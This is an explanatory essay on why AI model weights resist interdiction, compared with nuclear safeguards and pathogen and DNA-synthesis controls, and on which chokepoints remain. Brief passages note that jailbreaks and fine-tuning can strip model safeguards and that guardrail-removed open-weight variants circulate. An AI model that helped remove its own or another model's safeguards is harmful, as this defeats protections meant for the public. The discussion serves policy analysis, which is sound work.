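# Why AI Models Cannot Be Interdicted Like Nuclear or Biological Materials, and Which Control Points Remain

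## What interdiction is, and how an AI model is made and spread

Interdiction is stopping a transfer or a use between a supplier and a user, by seizing the goods, blocking their passage or refusing a service. Governments use it, alongside treaties and inspections, to keep nuclear and biological weapons away from states and groups that might use them. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now raise a similar worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists malicious computer code and expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons among the things that current systems can supply. A dangerous model is harder to interdict than a dangerous cargo because a trained model is a computer file. Making one takes scarce and expensive machinery, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, and nobody can recall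 the copies.

### What interdiction can aim at

Interdicting weapons mostly means searching and seizing cargo. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), participating states agree, as far as their laws allow, to board and search suspect ships, make suspect aircraft land for inspection, check goods that change vessels in their ports, and seize what they find. These measures require an object that is in one place at a time and that an officer can take away.

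The US military uses the word more broadly. In *Joint Interdiction Operations*, Aftergood (2007) quoted Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, under which interdiction includes any action to "divert, disrupt, delay, or destroy" an enemy's capabilities before the enemy can use them effectively. Aftergood (2016) discussed a later revision in *Interdiction and Deep Operations* and stressed that interdiction goes well beyond interception. The list includes delay, so slowing an enemy down is treated as worthwhile even if the enemy eventually gets the capability.

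A chokepoint is a step that every route to a capability must pass and that few actors control. If one company owns the best road but a second road exists, closing the first does little more than delay travellers. Even when every route requires the same step, a government has no one in particular to pressure if millions of people can perform that step on their own, as they can with copying a file.

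People often talk about "stopping" a dangerous technology without saying which of four aims they mean. The first is to prevent anyone from making it, for instance by denying them the material for a bomb. The second is to prevent its transfer to someone new once it exists. The third is to prevent its use by a person who already holds it or can reach it. The fourth is only to delay its making, transfer or use, perhaps so that defences can catch up.

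A control can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. If a customs officer seizes a crate of AI chips, the seizure stops that transfer. It prevents the buyer from making a model only if the buyer cannot find chips elsewhere, and it does nothing about models that already exist. If an AI company closes a customer's account, that customer can no longer use the model on that service, but the model stays where it was. So evidence that a control slowed the making of models is not evidence that it kept anyone from getting a finished model, and the reverse is also true.

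### From chip to file

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights record those strengths and determine the model's output for a given input. During training, software runs through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Inference means running the trained model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Both need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP.

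| Step | Physical or information | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Physical | Very few companies, at some stages only one |
| Data centre | Physical | Large cloud companies and the richest developers |
| Training run | Physical machines working on data and algorithms, which are information | Developers with access to a large cluster of chips |
| Weights file | Information | The developer, while the file stays secret |
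| Hosted service | Information, passing through the provider's machines | The provider |
| Publication and copying | Information | The developer before release, afterwards anyone with a copy |
| Modification | Information, with some compute | Anyone with the file, some skill and some chips |
| Inference on published weights | Information on physical chips | Anyone with the file and enough hardware, owned or rented |

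Chip manufacture involves the fewest companies of any step in making an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a supply chain in which a handful of companies dominate chip design, the machines that print the finest circuits, and fabrication. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, adds that a single company is often dominant. These counts are from 2024 and may have changed.

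The chips then go into data centres. The supercomputers that the nineteen researchers considered consist of tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields. They cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a large allocation of electricity. Most AI developers rent this capacity, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. These data centres are hard to hide, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Physical evidence begins to be insufficient at this stage, because an outsider who finds the building cannot tell what runs in it unless the owner monitors the machines and reports on them.

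A training run uses chips to turn data and algorithms into a model, which is itself information. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and takes far less compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once published so, apart from skilled people, hardware is the only ingredient that an outsider can physically withhold.

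A chokepoint must, by definition, lie on every route, but there are at least two partial ways around the large training run. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable models of the day), but it can spread existing abilities, even from a model whose weights are secret. The second is specialisation. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a general model such as GPT-4 took. The training run therefore seems to be a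 real chokepoint for large general-purpose models built from scratch, but a much weaker one for imitations and narrow tools.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the work of making it. At first, usually only the developer has the file, and what the developer does next largely determines what anyone can stop later.

### Hosted or published

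A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. Some closed models are for internal use only. Others are offered through an app or a programming interface (an API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. A few providers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. In all of these cases the weights stay on machines that the provider controls, so the provider can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit a customer's usage, close an account, and install a fix for all users at once. This is the closest AI comes to ordinary interdiction of a use, since a person who loses access also loses the capability, at least from that supplier.

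Users can bypass a hosted model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that customers can use fine-tuning services to override the safeguards. But a provider that notices either can still respond.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, alter and run. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers publish the weights without the training data or the training code. The difference matters little here because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

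A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its own model GLM-5.3 in stages, so it could have stopped at any point before the last one. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and finally it published the full weights.

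A downloaded model is a complete, working copy that still runs if the developer deletes the original. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes the model down, people who already have it can pass it on by other means. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party can shut off the supply. The developer also cannot see who holds copies or force them to install a corrected version. National borders do not stop copies from spreading, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared interest among countries.

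"Irrevocable" means that nobody can recall every copy, but takedowns can still reduce access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or rehosted. In terms of the four aims, a takedown prevents some transfers and delays others.

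Once the file is out, people change it. They fine-tune it on new data, compress it to run on smaller machines, or merge it with other models, all of which usually takes much less skill and compute than training from scratch. The same techniques can remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might do this into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They worry most about how the groups interact, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need only download it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, thousands of variants of advanced open-weight models with the guardrails deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face.

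A published model does nothing until someone runs it, which is called inference and requires hardware. The largest models do not run on a household computer at any useful scale. The nineteen researchers guessed in 2024 that a single copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips, while a popular service might need thousands. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can pay for the compute and the expertise. The NTIA expects large and heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, whose operators are subject to legal demands. It is unclear whether the need for hardware creates a chokepoint, because the chips that can run a finished model are in many more hands than the clusters that can train one, and users can rent them by the hour.

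### Properties for comparing targets

Uranium, a virus and a weights file differ in several ways that bear on interdiction, and it helps to keep these apart.

Scarcity is how hard something is to obtain. Producing enough fissile material for a bomb (highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain the chain reaction) takes a large industrial base and most likely the resources of a state, as a text in the Acronym Institute's disarmament collection observes, whereas terrorists who managed to obtain and deliver a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic with far less time, money and effort. Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that something is present or moving. Excludability is whether anyone can keep a particular person from getting it. Quantifiability is whether the amount can be measured, so that an inspector can set a limit or notice a loss. Advocates of chip controls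 say that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that their supply chain is concentrated.

Another difference is whether transfer or use depletes the stock. A smuggler who sells a kilogram of uranium has a kilogram less, and the loss shows up when someone weighs what remains. Chips are similar, since a chip can be in only one place and its owner cannot lend out computing power that is already in use. Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so counting the files after a theft would not reveal it.

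The last property is whether the holder can make more. Nobody can grow uranium from a sample, but a laboratory can grow a pathogen from one, and the holder of a weights file can copy it at will. Copying the file does not add computing power, so a thousand copies of a model on one machine do no more work than that machine's chips allow. Having the file also does not give its holder the means to train a better model.

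How an AI project scores on these properties depends on the step. At the data centre it somewhat resembles an enrichment plant, but a month later it is a file, unlike the goods customs officers are used to seizing. Comparing "AI" with uranium is therefore misleading unless the step is specified. If only the making of a model passes a physical chokepoint, the central question is what anyone can stop afterwards. A provider can still refuse users access to a hosted model. The options for published weights are weaker: slowing the spread of copies, controlling the hardware that runs them, or making the model less useful for harm before its release.

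## How nuclear material is controlled, and what the record shows

Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the material inside them, because they lost control of the knowledge almost at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which are pessimistic about secrecy. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep quiet about fission research, with limited success at best. Soviet spies then infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The basic physics is now in textbooks, but a state still needs several kilograms of fissile material to build a bomb.

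### Why the material is hard to make

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need about 4%, and a weapon needs highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235 and usually much more. Raising the share is hard because uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by only about 1%. A centrifuge separates them by spinning uranium gas very fast, but each machine separates so little that a plant links thousands of them and runs them for months.

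Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. It forms in a reactor as uranium fuel burns, and a reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium. Spent fuel is so radioactive that operators do this work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counted 18 civilian enrichment plants in 11 countries in 2012, and only five commercial reprocessing plants in operation. These counts exclude military and secret plants. Enrichment and reprocessing are a chokepoint because every route to a bomb requires one or the other, and few actors can do either. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that a country that helps another build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies notice relatively easily.

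Klyman and Piliero go too far, I think it is fair to object, when they call reprocessing a process with no peaceful purpose.

France and Japan have built their fuel policies around reprocessing spent fuel and mixing the extracted plutonium into new reactor fuel. Civilian enrichment plants also use machines that can make bomb material. Controlling these plants can limit access to bomb material, but because they also serve civilian industry, someone has to check what happens inside them.

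### Weighing the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects and audits nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

Nuclear safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction.

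Inspectors also have to find a loss in time to respond. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) set detection goals that roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
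| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the goal is looser than the danger: a month is three or four times as long as the conversion.

The audit works because material that leaves one place has to turn up in another. When Japan took delivery of fuel containing plutonium that France had been storing, its holdings at home rose by about 1.3 tonnes and its holdings overseas fell by about the same amount, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). Inspectors apply the same reasoning to a single plant. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what they find at the end of the period:

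**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a store starts with 100 kg of material, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If it holds 89 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. The unaccounted-for amount should be zero for countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigating. It is almost never zero when material flows through a plant as liquid or powder, because some sticks to the equipment, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error.

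In a large plant, those errors can add up to enough plutonium for several bombs. A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant is about this size. *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern* gives its full output as 7 tonnes a year, for which the same error would be 70 kg.

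A loss has to be larger still before the audit can reliably reveal it. Suppose that the 80 kg is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, written σ) and that inspectors will accept false alarms 5% of the time. They must then ignore any shortfall below about 1.65σ. For a real loss to cross that line 95% of the time, it must be about 1.65σ bigger again:

**Reliably detectable loss ≈ 3.3σ ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 260 kg**

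That is more than 30 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure, 246 kg, for a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 8 kg went missing, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing.

How much material can go missing undetected depends mostly on the size of the plant. A small German plant at Karlsruhe, which operated from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error there was 3 kg, and the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was about 10 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. Drawing up the balance more often also helps, because less material passes through in a week than in a year. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, and the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was 1% in 2001, the same as in 1990.

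These figures describe only the yearly audit, which the IAEA supplements with seals and cameras. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and the cameras cover places where inspectors cannot always be present. An anomaly does not prove that someone removed material, so inspectors still have to go back and measure. Kuperman and colleagues, who criticize the system, accept that seals and cameras are useful but argue that they cannot replace good accounting in a plant full of pipes and tanks.

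All this takes a lot of work, even with the operator's help. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, where inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. The small Karlsruhe plant later needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. The report calls Rokkasho the largest challenge the agency had faced, and one of its main lessons is that inspectors must be involved while engineers are still designing a plant.

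Inspectors also depend on the state for access. In 2004, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected commercial secrets. The two sides reached an agreement later that year. Iran is a worse case. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify a stock that they had estimated at about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. They could still have weighed the material if they had been able to reach it.

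### Suppliers and ships

Safeguards cover what a state declares or what inspectors discover. Export controls are meant to keep a state from buying equipment for a plant it never declares. A group of exporting countries now known as the Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971 and drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment. If a member exports something on the list to a state without nuclear weapons, the buyer must accept safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, has guidelines that cover technology as well as goods. It later added guidelines for dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also contribute a lot to a bomb programme. Neither group's guidelines are legally binding in themselves, although the Zangger Committee's spell out a duty that its members already have under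 the NPT. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws, so a supplier in a country with weak laws may face no real obstacle.

Once the goods are in transit, governments have to intercept them. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to release it because no law allowed anyone to confiscate the cargo. In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than 100 states now support its commitments on boarding and searching ships, but it created no new legal power to seize goods. On the high seas, generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so a foreign navy normally needs that country's consent to board. The United States has signed agreements with several of the big flag states to speed up requests for consent. In its own ports, a government can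 use its ordinary customs and criminal law.

The best-known interdiction of nuclear goods came a few months later. American and British intelligence agencies had tracked centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Dubai, where the parts were loaded onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The United States asked the German government for help, and German officials approached the shipping company, which agreed to send the ship to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials searched it there in October 2003 and removed containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts.

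The ship's owner agreed to divert it, so no navy had to force it to stop. The operation also needed intelligence about one particular cargo and a port whose government was willing to search the ship. If any of these had been missing, the parts would probably have reached Libya. One container escaped the search and arrived in March 2004, but by then Libya was dismantling its programme, and it reported the container to the IAEA.

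People still disagree about how much the seizure achieved. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programmes, and American officials presented the *BBC China* seizure as a success for the new initiative. But Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, after years of sanctions, and some former officials have said that the operation was separate from the initiative and would have happened without it. The seizure shows that governments can intercept a cargo they know about, but it is little evidence of how often they find out about such cargoes.

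### The network behind the cargo

The parts came from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs and knowledge of its suppliers home to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to make highly enriched uranium for its bomb. From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

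Supplier controls did not stop Khan's network, which traded for well over a decade even though Western intelligence agencies suspected Khan for much of that time. Yet its customers did not get bombs quickly. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received weapon design documents, but by the end of 2003 it was still far from enriching uranium on a useful scale. Iran bought its first designs and parts around 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Poor engineering and political hesitation must account for some of that delay, so export controls do not deserve all the credit. Still, a buyer with the plans and the money faced years of industrial work, during which other governments could find out and respond.

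Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs in the files of a family of engineers who had worked with Khan, and in 2008 the Swiss government confirmed that it had destroyed them. Some of the designs were electronic, and nobody could establish how many other copies existed. The nuclear regime had no way to recover copies it could not trace, and the same problem arises with published model weights. The need for physical equipment still offered protection, because anyone with centrifuge drawings would have to build the centrifuges before they could enrich uranium.

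### What the trafficking figures can tell us

Khan's customers were states. A terrorist group would be more likely to steal or buy nuclear material than to make it. The main public record of such theft and trafficking is the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, which sorts reported incidents by whether they probably involved trafficking or malicious use.

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Of these, 359, or nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent is unclear in the other 24%. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Many of the rest involved medical or industrial radiation sources, which could contaminate an area but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Most seizures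 of potentially weapons-usable material were of a few grams, and the last kilogram-scale seizure was in 1994.

BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) attributed almost 86% of incidents in the trafficking group to trafficking for profit and fewer than 2% to malicious use; the rest were scams and frauds. The IAEA said then that most traffickers appeared to be amateurs and that no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade. According to the description accompanying the 2026 figures, however, a few cases over the past decade had involved better resources and people with a criminal record in the trade. Late reports or new cases might explain the difference.

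Late reporting affects the yearly totals. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, and the IAEA (2025) judged three of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The total rose 60% to 236 in 2025, but the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports the IAEA's explanation that the increase came from states reporting older cases.

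Unreported cases are a harder problem. Reporting is voluntary, as Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* points out, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Some of the other 111 presumably had nothing to report, but others may have missed incidents or chosen not to disclose them. Smugglers who succeed are also much less likely to appear in the data than those who get caught. The IAEA does not know how many sales have gone through, so nobody can calculate what share of the traffic the authorities stop.

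Many ports and border crossings have radiation detectors. These catch some material and probably deter some people, but detection is imperfect and innocent cargo sets off false alarms, so it works best as a backup to guarding the material where it is. Even guarded material is exposed when it moves. Nearly 70% of the thefts reported in the past decade happened during authorised transport, and in more than half of those cases nobody has recovered the stolen material. The absence of any known kilogram-scale seizure for three decades is encouraging, but it could mean either that little material is on the market or that the rare serious seller avoids getting caught.

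### North Korea and the decades behind the rules

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors found the problem and the nonproliferation regime still failed. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but IAEA analysts concluded from samples taken at the site that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

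A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme, and inspectors used seals and cameras to verify the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006. Measurement had worked quite well, and the freeze probably held back plutonium production for eight years. But safeguards can only detect violations. They depend on other governments to act, and none was willing to accept the consequences of stopping North Korea by force.

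A clean safeguards result may cover only part of a country's nuclear activity. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. They remain outside the NPT, and their agreements cover only the facilities and materials they have placed under inspection.

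The existing rules developed slowly, often after something had gone wrong. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works in Hatz's review argues that Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Khan's exposure helped bring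 about a UN Security Council resolution in April 2004 that requires every state to control exports of weapons-related goods.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much controls on material contributed to this. The scarcity of material gave governments time, and inspections made cheating riskier, but many states that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programmes and dropped them under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for their defence.

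## How pathogens and synthetic DNA are controlled, and what the record shows

Pathogens are harder to control than uranium but easier to control than model weights. Anyone who wants to start an epidemic needs physical material, laboratory equipment and practical skill, and governments can try to withhold each of these. But a small sample can grow into a large one, many dangerous organisms live in the wild, and scientists have published the genetic sequences of many of the viruses that worry governments most. People can copy those sequences as easily as a file of model weights.

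### Why weighing a stock means little

The balance that nuclear inspectors draw up needs two extra terms for a living organism:

**Closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments + growth − deaths**

Unlike uranium, bacteria multiply, and their growth can far exceed every other change in a stock, since thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion. If someone takes a trace from a vial and the laboratory later grows a fresh batch, the closing stock can look normal. The thief can grow the trace too, so an inspector can infer almost nothing about the danger from the amount taken. Biology therefore has no real counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity.

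US law distinguishes bacteria and viruses, which reproduce, from toxins, which are poisons that living things make and which do not reproduce. The main US rules exempt a researcher who holds less than a set weight of a toxin such as ricin, but they have no such exemption for bacteria and viruses.

Counting vials can still help a laboratory notice the theft of a whole one, but the count is only as reliable as the laboratory's records. In 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the virus.

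Some pathogens can also be obtained from nature. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil and infects livestock, so guarding laboratory stocks cannot cut off every source of it. Smallpox no longer circulates, so an attacker would have to steal it or build it. Controls on samples and synthetic DNA therefore matter most for viruses that no longer exist in nature.

### Vetting the people who hold samples

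Because the material is so hard to measure, governments mostly control who may work with it and where. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program covers roughly sixty dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it holds, uses or transfers any of them, keep an inventory, and report losses. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, also describes inspections and an FBI security check on everyone who works with the agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme, which covers only the listed agents.

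An insider seems to have caused the worst known failure of access control in the United States. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people became infected and five died, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Another 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute and had authorised access to the bacteria. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences committee said in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

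If the FBI was right, an export licence or a border search would have made no difference, because the attacker already had the material. An audit by weight would not have caught him either. In 2001 a laboratory had to register only if it shipped or received select agents. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002 and tightened the checks on staff. But a background check looks for problems such as a criminal record, and a scientist with decades of respectable service would probably pass. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. It is hard to say how much this has helped. The United States has had no comparable attack since, but very few insiders may have wanted to attempt one.

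Authorised people also spread material by mistake. For years the US Defense Department sent laboratories in several states and other countries live anthrax that the senders thought they had killed, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* recounts.

### Exports, borders and a treaty without inspectors

The Australia Group is the biological counterpart of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It is an informal arrangement that began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons from ingredients it bought abroad. Its 43 members agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment that should need an export licence. As with the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, each member applies the lists through its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through export regulations.

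American export controls cover information as well as physical samples. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that they apply to proprietary information on how to produce pathogens such as Nipah virus. Sharing that information with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But the rules exclude information that is already public without restriction, which lawyers call the published exclusion. A company may therefore need a licence to send the 1918 influenza virus abroad, but it does not need one to send the virus's published genome.

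Bloomfield and his co-authors argue that these controls can increase the risk. AI companies want foreign experts to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results may count as controlled information. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish such tests in weeks. They accept that the rules also give developers a reason to test, because a developer could be in breach if its public model supplied controlled information to foreigners.

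Border officers have no equivalent for pathogens of the radiation detectors that ports use for nuclear material. A vial of virus looks much like any other medical sample. Homeland Security Newswire reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, and that US interdictions have mostly been luck. Officials discovered some unlicensed laboratories by accident. As with nuclear smuggling, nobody can tell from the finds how much got through.

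The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some merit, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a state can destroy an illegal batch and grow another after the inspectors leave.

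Without inspectors, though, a violation can stay hidden for a long time. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line of cases downwind of a military plant. The Russian government acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

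### When a sequence replaces a sample

All of these controls rest on the assumption that an attacker has to obtain a sample, and DNA synthesis weakens that assumption. A customer sends a company a sequence as text, and the company makes the matching molecule and mails it. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the event that led private firms to take the first steps against misuse. JCVI, the genomics institute that Craig Venter founded, later warned that a bioterrorist might build a virus from its sequence without having a physical sample.

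The best-known case is horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had reconstructed it from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, according to Podchaser's transcript of a WIRED podcast. People immediately asked whether someone could do the same with smallpox. The case shows that sequence information can replace a physical sample, at least for that family of viruses. It is much weaker evidence about who could do this, because the team consisted of experienced virologists with a working laboratory.

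Synthetic DNA can also be controlled when it is made. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous sequences and checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls the suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability.

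That is true only in a loose sense, because someone with a natural or stolen sample doesn't need to order the whole genome. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on the premises. And there are many suppliers, about 34% of them in China by ChinaTalk's count, so one careless firm can fill an order that the others refuse.

### What happened when people placed test orders

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A small fragment is harmless, but the purchase showed that nobody was required to check such orders. Large suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has long estimated that its members hold around 80% of world gene synthesis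 capacity.

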